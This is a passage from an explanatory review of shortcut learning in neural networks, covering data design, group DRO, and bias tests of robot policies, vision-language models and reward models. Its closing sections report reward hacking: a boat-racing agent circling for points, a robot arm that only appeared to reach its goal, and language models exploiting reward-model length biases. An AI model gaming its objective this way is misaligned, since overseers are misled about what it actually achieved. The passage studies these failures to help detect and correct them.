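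Researchers could then match each miss with several successful detections of similar objects at the same distance and with similar contrast. In a hypothetical sample, 60 of 200 misses of clearly visible vehicles and 200 of 2,000 matched detections might occur in low sun. The odds of low sun would be almost four times as high among the misses (60 to 140) as among the detections (200 to 1,800). Low sun would then matter for some reason other than hiding the vehicles.

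That reason could still be unfamiliarity rather than a shortcut. To tell which, investigators would need to cross-tabulate the training data and test the network on recordings with counterfactual edits to the light. They could also use the edits to find cues that the crash video would not show. A network that relied on the shadow under a car, as the depth network MonoDepth did, might lose the car ahead in fog because fog softens shadows. From the crash report, investigators could not tell whether the network had lost the car because its shadow was softened or because the fog had hidden the car itself.

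In its July request, NHTSA asked about training data only for the software that detects impaired cameras, not for the networks that detect vehicles and pedestrians. It also did not ask Tesla to rerun recordings under different light. These limits are reasonable for a regulator deciding on a recall, because a car that doesn't warn its driver in fog is dangerous whatever its network has learned.

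## Collecting data and setting tests so that conditions cannot predict the label

A developer who controls the photography can prevent a weather shortcut instead of searching for one afterward. The most thorough way is a crossed design, which records every label under every condition. If the woods are photographed with and without tanks equally often in both sunshine and cloud, the sky does not help a network predict the label. However, the number of combinations grows quickly as more conditions are added.

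### How the cells multiply

Suppose a developer wants to photograph woodland with two labels ("vehicle" and "empty"), four kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog and snow), three kinds of light (day, dusk and night), four seasons and five places. That gives 2 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 480 combinations. At 50 photos each, the developer needs 24,000 photos, which is not many. Covering the 240 combinations of weather, light, season and place is harder, because a team has to be at the right site when the right weather arrives for each one. Some combinations, such as snow in summer, may never occur.

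Software testers reduce the number of combinations with *pairwise coverage*, which requires every pair of values from different lists to occur together at least once, such as fog with night, but not every combination of three or more. This takes at least as many cells as the product of the two longest lists' lengths, here 5 × 4 = 20. If every combination is possible, 20 cells are enough to cover these five lists.

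The drawback is that combinations of three values can go unnoticed, as in this small design with two kinds of weather and two kinds of light.

| Weather | Light | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | Day | Vehicle |
| Wet | Day | Empty |
| Dry | Night | Empty |
| Wet | Night | Vehicle |

Every pair of values occurs exactly once. Weather alone and lighting alone each predict the label no better than chance, but together they predict it perfectly. A condition-only baseline would find this leak only if it received both conditions at once.

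A better plan is to use pairwise coverage for the conditions and photograph both labels on every visit. Twenty visits then fill 40 cells, and no combination of the listed conditions can predict the label, because each visit supplies equal numbers of photographs for each label. The model may still fail in the 220 combinations that nobody visited, but it would fail because they were unfamiliar. The team should also toss a coin to decide whether the vehicle comes first, to avoid the mistake of Whitby's photographer.

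Test sets need the same planning. Weather, light and place alone have 60 three-way combinations, and 20 visits can cover at most 20 of them, so a detector that fails only on wet nights at one site could easily pass. Each combination also needs enough independent scenes, and 50 frames from one visit don't count as 50 scenes. If a detector finds the vehicle in all of *n* independent scenes, its miss rate under those conditions is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, which is 6 percent for 50 scenes and 1 percent for 300.

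### Four routes and 25 scenarios

Gohari and colleagues compared three detectors on driving images that cover nearly every combination of road type and condition. The recordings come from a master's thesis by Du (2024), *Development and analysis of a small-scale controlled dataset with various weather conditions*, which describes seven weather and lighting conditions on four types of road. The set includes 25 of the 28 possible pairings. The highway, residential and rural routes lack recordings in ordinary good light ("sufficient light"), which exist only for the campus route.

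The set also doesn't cross weather with light. Fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light form a single list, so there is no cell for rain at night. Crossing four kinds of weather, including clear, with four levels of light would give 16 cells per route and 64 in total. The current set can't show whether a detector that works in rain and in darkness also works in both together.

Gohari and colleagues balanced their hand-labeled test images across the scenarios and the car's five cameras, but not across object classes. Cars make up 59.9 percent of the marked objects and people 17.7 percent. They also preferred images that contained at least one object, which leaves few empty scenes for counting false detections. The automatically labeled training images are also uneven, with 58,075 from the campus and 15,155 from the highway. To find out whether a condition predicts a class in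 this set, a developer would still have to cross-tabulate the two.

### Recording the same place twice

Driving the same streets in different conditions keeps location from predicting lighting. Michigan State University's *Data initiative makes autonomous vehicles safer in all four seasons* describes a dataset of more than 100,000 frames from one route in East Lansing, with virtually every scene recorded in all four seasons.

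The team that later made ACDC did this for day and night with Dark Zurich. According to *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019), a car with a camera drove repeated laps in Zurich. The training set has 3,041 daytime, 2,920 twilight and 2,416 night images, all unlabeled. Annotators labeled another 151 night images from a lap reserved for testing, with the help of daytime views of the same places. The later *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020) raised the number of labeled night images to 201.

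The daytime views mattered because lighting can affect the labels. The team inspected 345 night images with detailed labels in BDD100K, another driving dataset, and found severe labeling errors in about 70 percent. If annotators mark dark buildings as sky, a network trained on their labels will learn to do the same, and a test with similar labels will count the mistake as correct.

The pairs in Dark Zurich are only approximate. *GPS-GLASS* (2022), which used them to train a night network, explains that each image is paired with the one taken at the nearest GPS position. The two images can be meters apart and the traffic has changed between them, so they may show the same buildings but usually not the same cars.

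Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DarkDriving*, aligned day and night images much more closely by working on a closed 69-acre test field, where they parked cars at fixed spots and controlled the street lamps. A person first drove each route at about 9 miles per hour while the car recorded its path. The car then drove itself along that path once by day and once at night, finding its position by matching its lidar readings to a detailed three-dimensional map. A program paired each daytime image with the night image taken from the nearest position and kept the pair only if the two positions were at most 5 centimeters apart.

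The car drove itself because small differences in steering change the image a lot, and no human driver can repeat a route precisely enough to avoid them. A sideways camera shift *s* moves an object at distance *Z* by *fs*/*Z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. The camera's resolution and field of view give an *f* of about 3,270. At 20 meters, a 5-centimeter shift moves another car in the image by 8 pixels, and a 2-meter shift, which is plausible with GPS, moves it by about 330. A half-degree difference in heading moves the whole image by 29 pixels.

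The program produced 13,811 image pairs from 23 pairs of drives. Four people then removed those in which something had moved or the alignment was off by decimeters, which left 9,538. The images cover six types of road and 12 arrangements of street lamps and headlights. Only cars are labeled.

Wang and colleagues tested the detector YOLOv11 on the night images, counting a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. Its average precision fell from 0.316 with no training on the dataset to 0.166 after further training on the daytime images. The daytime images showed the same places and parked cars, so a change in either can't explain the drop. Degradation of the night images can't explain it either, because both tests used the same ones. The detector had apparently become more dependent on how cars look in daylight. That could include a cue such as the shadow under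 a car, but the experiment doesn't identify one.

A second network, trained on the pairs to turn night images into daytime ones, raised the retrained detector's score to 0.550. The score would probably be lower on new roads. The researchers split each drive at random into training and test images, so the second network had trained on daytime images of most of the test locations. On night images from nuScenes, after some extra training, the same method raised one camera detector's average precision only from 0.134 to 0.148.

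With aligned pairs of day and night images, researchers can count the cars that a detector finds by day but misses at night, and sort them by how visible they are. Wang and colleagues report detection scores only for the night images, so this count has yet to be done.

### Satellite images paired by season

Satellites return to the same place every few days, so pairing images of a place from different seasons takes almost no effort. For *Seasonal Contrast* (2021), Mañas, Lacoste and colleagues collected five images of each of about 200,000 places, taken roughly three months apart, and used them to train a network without labels.

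Training makes the network's embeddings of a matching pair similar and those of other images different, by minimizing

loss = −log [ exp(*q*·*k*⁺/*τ*) / (exp(*q*·*k*⁺/*τ*) + Σ exp(*q*·*k*⁻/*τ*)) ]

Here *q* is the embedding of one image, *k*⁺ is the embedding of its match, and each *k*⁻ is the embedding of an image that should not match it. The dot product measures similarity, and *τ* is a constant. If one image shows a field under snow and its match shows the same field when it is green, the network can reduce the loss only by representing the two alike, which discourages it from encoding snow.

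Ignoring the season entirely would discard information that some tasks need. Mañas and colleagues therefore gave the network three outputs during training. The first was trained to stay the same despite changes in season and artificial changes such as cropping and altered colors, the second despite changes in season only, and the third despite artificial changes only. Because the third output still had to vary with the season, the layers shared by all three had to keep seasonal information. The table compares this method with two simpler ones on two land-cover tasks and one change-detection task. The measures differ between columns, but higher is better in all of them.

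| Training without labels | Land cover, BigEarthNet | Land cover, EuroSAT | Urban change, Onera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each date treated as a different image | 70.8 | 83.7 | 40.7 |
| All dates treated as the same image | 73.6 | 89.5 | 40.1 |
| Seasonal Contrast | 77.0 | 93.1 | 46.9 |

Ignoring the season helped with land cover, which rarely changes between June and December, but not with finding changes. Keeping both kinds of information worked best on all three tasks. But the tests used ordinary held-out images, so the gains don't prove that the network had stopped using the season as a shortcut. Training the final classifier on summer images and testing it on winter ones would have tested this more directly.

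Later results were less favorable. Burgert, Hackel and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-based Geographical Regularization*, noticed that in another team's earlier comparison, the season-paired network had been trained on four times as many images as the other network. When they trained both methods on the same images, from about 62,500 places at four dates each, pairing by season helped on two of six tests and hurt on four, mostly by small amounts. On So2Sat, a set of city images, it lowered the score from 94.9 to 91.5 when the test images were a random sample, but raised it from 74.3 to 75.7 when they came from separate areas. We would expect this if random splits raise the scores of networks that recognize when and where an image was taken, but one dataset is weak evidence for that.

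### Repairing unbalanced data

Often the data already exist, and nobody can take the missing photos. In the woodland example, 475 vehicles appear under cloud and 25 in sunshine, and the numbers are reversed for empty woods. The three common repairs all require knowing each image's condition as well as its label.

*Subsampling* keeps 25 photos from each of the four groups and discards the other 900. *Reweighting* keeps everything but counts each exception 19 times as heavily, since 475/25 = 19. Either way, the sky no longer predicts the label. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, changes what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images. As Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) define it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, group DRO instead looks for the weights *θ* that solve

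min over *θ* of max over *g* of *L*_*g*(*θ*)

where *L*_*g* is the average loss in group *g*. Suppose the loss is 0.1 for the two large groups, 1.2 for vehicles in sunshine and 1.0 for empty woods under cloud. The average over all photos is 0.15, which looks good, but group DRO works on the 1.2. In practice, the program keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high.

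Group DRO failed at first for large networks because they can memorize their training images. Once the loss is near zero in every group, no group does worse than another in training, even if the network has only memorized the exceptions. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair and few of the blond people were men, ordinary training and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 percent. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents memorization, group DRO scored 86.7 percent and ordinary training 37.8 percent. A network that can't memorize has to get some images wrong, and with ordinary training those are the exceptions. On Waterbirds, the scores with the penalty were 84.6 percent for group DRO and 21.3 percent for ordinary training.

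In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues then tested whether the simpler repairs would work as well. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method and ran each combination five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The last two tasks use text.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
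|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Reweighting groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. On the two image tasks, the differences between the three repairs were within the variation between runs. Each pass through the data took 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 minutes with group DRO.

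In the first row, ordinary training scored 85.5 percent on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0 percent in Sagawa and colleagues' standard setup with the same type of network. The score was probably higher because Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with known groups. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer with a limited budget for recording weather and light should therefore start with the validation images.

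The validation images must include enough exceptions. If a fifth of the woodland photos are used for validation, only five of them show vehicles in sunshine, so one more mistake lowers that group's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Delzer and Bender compared methods using scarce data with very strong correlations, and found that having so few exceptions made choosing settings unreliable. The most consistent method in their tests adds counterfactual edits to the training images, and it was the only one they compared that needed no group labels.

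The balancing method can matter too. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares keeping a subset of the images, repeating the rare ones and weighting the rare ones more heavily. The choice greatly affected worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA but hardly changed average accuracy.

If the conditions were not recorded, time stamps and weather reports may supply them. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also describes a method that learns from a small set of images with known conditions and estimates the conditions in the rest. Selecting or reweighting images cannot make up for a combination that is missing entirely, such as vehicles in sunshine.

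Exact balance may not be necessary. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated how well a simple classifier would do with a wide range of mixes of two labels and two conditions. The balanced mix scored 92.1 percent on average over the four groups, and a tenth of all the mixes scored at least 91.8. In experiments with 343 mixes of each of four datasets, many unbalanced mixes also did as well as the balanced one. The condition never matched the label in more than 87.5 percent of either class in these experiments, so they don't show that the woodland photos' 95 percent is acceptable.

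The calculation also shows which change to the mix would raise accuracy fastest, and this is not always a move toward equal groups. On one version of Waterbirds, repeating images until the groups were equal left worst-group accuracy at 36.6 percent, while repeating them toward the calculated target raised it to 54.1 percent. Pan and colleagues chose this example because their theory predicted a large gap. Their subsampling figures contain a mistake, since they put the worst group's accuracy above the average across groups. The method would be most useful for deciding which cell to photograph next, but the mathematics becomes unwieldy with more than two or three properties.

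### When a cue is worth keeping

Balancing can lower average accuracy if the cue is informative and will remain so. In the woodland example, following the weather gives better average accuracy than following the object cue as long as more than 90 percent of the photos in use pair sky and label as the training photos did. A developer who is confident that they will, and who cares only about average accuracy, does better without balancing.

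Crops are sown, ripen and are harvested on a schedule, so seasonal change helps distinguish one field from another. *Time2Agri* (2025) therefore argues that training a network to ignore seasonal change is a poor choice for farmland. *SSL4Eco* (2025), which concerns ecology, adopts the Seasonal Contrast method because it keeps season-specific features alongside the others. Mañas and colleagues likewise expected that ignoring the season would make deforestation harder to track.

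Some of the seasonal cues in these examples describe the subject itself, such as the state of a crop in May. Others, such as the length of a shadow, indicate the date, which helps only while floods or harvests keep to the same calendar. A network trained to ignore everything seasonal loses the information about the crop along with the information about the date.

A developer who balances the training data can often still use weather as evidence by adding it back as a separate number. Suppose a flood detector trained on balanced data gives an image a log-odds score of 3, which would mean a 95 percent chance of flooding if floods were as common as dry land. If 20 percent of places are flooded in stormy weeks, the developer adds ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, and the chance becomes 83 percent. If only 1 percent are flooded in clear weeks, the developer adds ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60, and the chance becomes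 17 percent. This calculation is exact if the detector's probabilities are accurate and its training data had equal numbers of each label in each kind of weather. An operator can also inspect and change the two rates, for example by raising the 1 percent as soon as a dam bursts in clear weather. This is impossible when the association is stored in the network's weights.

### What safety standards ask for

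A safety case for a driving system usually begins with its operational design domain (ODD). ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a broken part. Developers who follow it look for *triggering conditions*, circumstances in a driving scenario that can cause unsafe behavior, such as a low sun that blinds a camera.

The concept of a triggering condition describes degradation better than it describes shortcuts. Low sun can blind a camera regardless of what is on the road. A shortcut failure is triggered by a combination of label and condition, such as a pedestrian on a dark street when hardly any training images showed pedestrians in the dark. A developer who tests only whether the system works in the dark could miss this failure, because most dark streets are empty and the system handles those correctly.

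Other documents address the data more directly. Gannamaneni and colleagues write that ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, and 2023 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency are among the works that stress complete, high-quality data, in most cases through an operational design domain (ODD). They don't mention a test for association between label and condition, but they summarize several documents in one sentence, so some of those documents may still require such a test.

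Good coverage of each condition and each label does not stop the condition from predicting the label. The woodland dataset has 500 cloudy photos and 500 sunny ones, and 500 photos with vehicles and 500 without, yet the sky predicts the label 95 percent of the time. A reviewer who checked conditions and labels separately would find both perfectly balanced. The dataset would also pass a requirement that every combination of condition and label contain at least one photo.

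Representative data, which EASA asks for in its guidance, can make conditions more predictive of the label. If pedestrians are rare on the roads at night, a representative sample will contain few of them, and darkness will predict their absence. Developers need a representative test set to estimate how often a system will fail in use, and a separate crossed set, with enough scenes with and without pedestrians in both daylight and darkness, to find out whether the system relies on darkness.

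A requirement to report the association between conditions and labels would be easy to add. The developer would report the number of images for each label under each condition in the ODD, the accuracy (averaged over labels) of a baseline that predicts the label from conditions alone, and the model's worst-group accuracy, with a minimum number of independent scenes per group. The baseline should be given the conditions together as well as one at a time, because of designs like the wet-and-dry example above.

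### Conditions that nobody listed

Crossed designs, reweighting and group DRO work only for conditions someone has named. Balancing one condition can even strengthen a shortcut based on another. Suppose the 25 photos of vehicles in sunshine all come from one afternoon at a site with a red fence. They make up 2.5 percent of the original photos but carry a quarter of the total weight after reweighting, which makes a red fence a strong predictor of a vehicle.

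The makeup of a group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a Waterbirds experiment in which the mix of species within the rare group differed between training and testing. Most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy, even though the rare group was one of their predefined groups. Similarly, the group "pedestrian at night" could consist of people under street lamps in training but people on unlit roads in use.

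The best protection against conditions that nobody has thought of is to randomize the order of photography, as Dietterich recommends, and to spread each label over many sessions. Suppose there are two labels, each session records only one of them, and an unlisted condition, such as a smear on the lens, has an independent 50% chance of being present in each session. With two sessions per label, the chance that the condition separates the labels perfectly is 2/2⁴, or one in eight. With five sessions per label, it is 2/2¹⁰, or one in 512. If there are 100 such conditions, a developer should expect about 12 perfect shortcuts with two sessions per label and 0.2 with five. Taking more photos in each session does not change these numbers.

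## The same tests applied to reward models, language models and robot policies

Cross-tabulation, planted cues and counterfactual edits work for any model if researchers can count its training examples or change its inputs. Researchers have published such tests of robot policies (networks that turn camera images, and usually instructions, into movements), vision-language models, and reward models (which score a language model's answers during training). The suspected cue may be the camera angle, an umbrella or the length of an answer, but it is seldom lighting.

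### Robot policies that follow the camera angle

Large robot datasets combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined the largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, which has more than a million recordings. Most of its sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks, and only 3.7 percent of pairs of sub-datasets share any task. In a simulator, the researchers told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

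Their explanation uses mutual information. If two equally large sub-datasets share no tasks and no camera angles, the angle reveals which sub-dataset a recording came from, so angle and task share exactly 1 bit. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average entropy of the two, which gives

normalized mutual information = 4 / (*C* + 4)

where *C* adds up the entropies of task and angle within each sub-dataset. With one task and one angle in each, *C* is 0 and the result is 1. With four tasks and four angles in each, *C* is 8 and the result is 0.33. They conclude that variety within sub-datasets weakens the correlation. But the angle still reveals 1 bit about the task in both cases. Variety makes the leak a smaller share of what there is to learn, while only overlap between the sub-datasets can remove it.

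The researchers tested this with a planted cue. A simulated arm had to pick up a bowl from one of several positions and put it on a plate. One sub-dataset paired some positions, and the matching instructions, with one range of camera angles, and the other paired different positions with a different range. The test swapped the pairings. Besides measuring the success rate, the researchers had people watch videos of the trials and give each one a shortcut score. A trial scored 1 if the robot did the task that had accompanied the camera angle in training, 0.5 if its behavior was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even unsuccessfully. Like a test of the direction of errors, this score distinguishes reliance on the wrong cue from poor execution of the right task.

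Widening the range of angles within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced the shortcut in all three policies tested, including π0, which had already trained on large robot datasets. But increasing the number of angles from two to ten, with a different angle for each of the ten tasks, reduced the success rate of a policy called MiniVLA to zero. The angle then identified the exact task, providing log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits of information about it instead of 1.

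The researchers repeated the experiment with a real arm and two cameras. They trained π0 on 20 demonstrations of moving one object, all filmed from the left, and 20 of moving another, all filmed from the right. They then tried two remedies.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.60 | 20% |
| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |
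| With a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |

Adding a third object, seen from both cameras, linked the sub-datasets and helped the robot, even though the first two objects were still seen from only one camera each. If all four combinations were equally common, this would only have halved the mutual information between object and camera, to 0.5 bits. In Shaya's radar experiment, by contrast, adding some of the missing combinations made the remaining vehicle types harder to recognize. The robot may have done better because its instructions named the target, while the radar network had only the image. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only ten trials per condition.

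Lighting is mainly a harmless case in this study. In one sub-dataset, Language Table, the light changed occasionally but independently of the task, so Xing and colleagues expect no shortcut from it. In another, people moving around the laboratory changed the background over time while the tasks also changed, much as the bubbles changed in Dietterich's insect photographs. The researchers inferred both points from the structure of the data, and they acknowledge that they can't say which cues the policies trained on the full collection use.

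### Misleading cues in questions about images

The training data of a vision-language model are too large to cross-tabulate every possible cue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from errors, as slice discovery does. GPT-4o was given 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and answered 11,225 incorrectly. It then picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might explain, and people accepted 194 of these. For instance, an umbrella might lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy when the sun is visible. In this example the weather is the label and the umbrella is the shortcut, the reverse of the tank story.

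To check each suspected cue, the researchers generated ten images with it and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the cue if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate when it was present. With only ten images of each kind, some cues would pass by luck. A model that was right 70 percent of the time on both kinds would show such a drop in 11 percent of cases, and at least one of three independent models would do so in about 30 percent. But 124 of the 194 cues (64 percent) passed, so luck can't explain most of them.

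These 124 cues form the SpuriVerse benchmark. The best of 15 models scored 37.9 percent on the original questions, below the 40.7 percent expected from random guessing. This is partly because the benchmark includes only questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and o3, are also well behind current ones.

The training experiment is more informative. The researchers trained models on most of the cues and tested them on the others, about 25 in all. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

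| Additional training | Questions with unseen cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original questions with other cues | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with other cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to ignore dominant cues in general, and that its accuracy on ordinary questions fell because it had relied on shortcuts to answer them. It may instead have learned a new shortcut. In the generated images, the cue always pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could do well by avoiding the most obvious answer. This would also lower its accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Testing the trained model on images of umbrellas in real rain would help distinguish these explanations.

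### Driving answers without the picture

A model can also seem robust to bad weather because it makes little use of the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which tests 12 vision-language models on questions about nuScenes driving images under 15 kinds of corruption, including darkness, fog, rain and snow. People's accuracy fell considerably, but most models' accuracy hardly changed, which a metamorphic test would have counted as a success.

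The researchers then replaced the images with black ones. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33 percent. People scored 93.3 percent with clean images.

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
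| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |

With a black image, the model has only the question to go on, which makes the test a condition-only baseline. The question often gave the object's coordinates and the camera that had recorded it, from which a model could guess how the object was moving. A model could also score well by giving the most common answer. In the dataset that DriveBench builds on, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6 percent of the questions about the car's own behavior, so Xie and colleagues rebalanced them. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" under every corruption.

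Equal scores don't prove that a model ignored the image. GPT-4o could have used the clean images and answered a different 59 percent of the questions correctly. Comparing its answers question by question would show how often the image changed them.

Many models became less accurate when the question mentioned the image's corruption, partly because they began to reply that they couldn't tell from such an image. The benchmark counts that reply as wrong, although it may be the most useful one for a driver in thick fog.

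### Editing answers to test a reward model

Developers often train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which someone has chosen the better one. If people tend to choose longer answers because they are more complete, the reward model may learn to reward length.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such shortcuts with counterfactual edits. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features (length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. On average, the tested models' preferences conflicted with the majority's in 39.4 percent of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

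The human judgments were necessary because it isn't always obvious whether a text edit should change the score. Changing the light doesn't change whether an image contains a tank, but turning an answer into a list may make it better. The reward models strongly favored lists, and people mostly preferred them too.

The researchers also tabulated people's choices in 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer in a pair used a list, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. The figure was 54.4 percent for jargon, so either the reward models had greatly amplified a weak correlation or their preference for jargon came partly from another source, such as the language models they were built from.

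As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer exaggerated one of the features. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell to 32.5 percent, but their disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for agreement with the user. Since the new pairs had exaggerated features only in the rejected answers, the reward models could learn the opposite correlation. A crossed design would also add these features to chosen answers.

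*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of overcorrection in other reward models, using school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a short correct one and a long correct one, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. A reward model may reasonably prefer the shorter correct answer, but length alone should not make it prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. An older model chose the correct answer over the wrong one more often when the correct answer was long, whereas several newer models, trained on data that developers had selected to remove the preference for length, did so less often when it was long.

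When Fein and colleagues made a smaller edit, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 percent.

They then reduced the length bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations for long correct answers and for short ones, then scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get a direction **p**. Replacing each activation **h** with **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p** removes the part along **p**. The gap between long and short answers shrank without a loss of accuracy on short ones. This worked less well for agreement with the user, probably because no single direction represents it.

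### Why a text edit changes more than one thing

LightSim can move the sun without moving the cars, but a program that lengthens an answer has to add words, which may bring in information, repetition or mistakes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) showed how such side effects can mislead. The researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. The reward model's score for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for a penalty on starting with a vowel.

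Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o changed the new review back to begin with a vowel, and the review still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. The second rewrite serves the same purpose as a sham edit of an image, because both versions carry the editing program's side effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used this method.

Double rewriting showed a much smaller effect of length on several leading reward models than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues argue that the reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. But double rewriting is reliable only if the side effects of rewriting are similar in both directions and don't interact with the feature being studied. Length may fail the first condition, since lengthening an answer tends to add detail and shortening it tends to remove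 detail. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model rated ordinary rewrites 9.4 out of 10 when they added a feature and 8.0 when they removed one, which also suggests that the two directions differ.

*DynaCF* (2026) instead rejects edits that change too much. It shortens an answer only when the chosen answer is much longer than the rejected one, then checks how many words the original and the edit share. The check is stricter for math and code, where a small change can make a correct answer wrong.

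### Cues that nobody can list

A developer can list and measure the weather, the hour and the height of the sun, but no comparable list exists of the features that might stand in for quality in a written answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five such features. Fein and colleagues added others, including the order of the answers and their resemblance to a particular language model's style, but neither study could show that its list was complete.

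*UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches for superficial cues without being given a list of them. In the preference dataset RewardBench2, it found known cues such as length, formatting and apologetic refusals. In one of the six subsets, none of 95 candidate cues was significant. That subset may have no superficial cues, or it may have some that the program can't express.

Correcting known cues one at a time may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated features, so correcting one bias pushes a language model trained against the reward model toward the other biases.

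Unlike a tank detector, which can't change the weather in its images, a language model can also produce the cue itself, such as longer answers. Suppose quality and length vary independently among a language model's answers, and a reward model gives length half as much weight as quality, with both measured in standard deviations. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will then be about 0.8 standard deviations longer than average. Training the language model on such answers would make its next ones even longer.

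### What the tank story teaches

Yudkowsky used the tank story to illustrate what he considered one of the most fundamental problems in AI. The training photographs fitted both "tank" and "cloudy day", and contained nothing to indicate which concept the researchers meant. This argument holds whether or not the story is true. Xing and colleagues' robot had the same problem, because its first demonstrations fitted both "follow the instruction" and "do what goes with this camera".

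In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern accepts that dataset bias exists but thinks the tank story exaggerates it. The essay cites a 2011 comparison in which a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57 to 36 percent on another dataset's images. The drop is large, but the classifier had still learned something about cars. Gwern also expects the problem to be self-limiting in systems that keep learning, because each mistake becomes a new training example. The story may also encourage complacency by suggesting that AI fails in obvious, slightly comic ways.

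Gwern is more worried about systems that pursue the wrong objective. In one example from the essay, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets, so it went in circles hitting them and never finished the race. More representative data would not have helped, and a more capable program would only have collected more points. By contrast, a network that relies on clouds to identify tanks becomes less useful when the weather changes.

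Gwern's argument that dataset bias is mild has gaps. A classifier with an average accuracy of 36 percent can still be wrong on every image in some group. Mistakes become useful training examples only if someone notices and labels them, and a reward model that overrates long answers may not make any obvious mistakes.

Biased data and a wrong objective are also hard to separate in reward models. If a reward model learns from its training data to favor length, that bias becomes part of the language model's objective. Another of Gwern's examples can be understood this way. A simulated robot arm, scored by a network trained to predict people's ratings, learned to stop between the camera and its goal, where it only appeared to have reached the goal. The objective was wrong because the two positions looked the same from the camera angle people had rated. Ratings from a second angle would probably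 have corrected it. More ratings or images would not have corrected the boat race, because a person had written its scoring rule directly.
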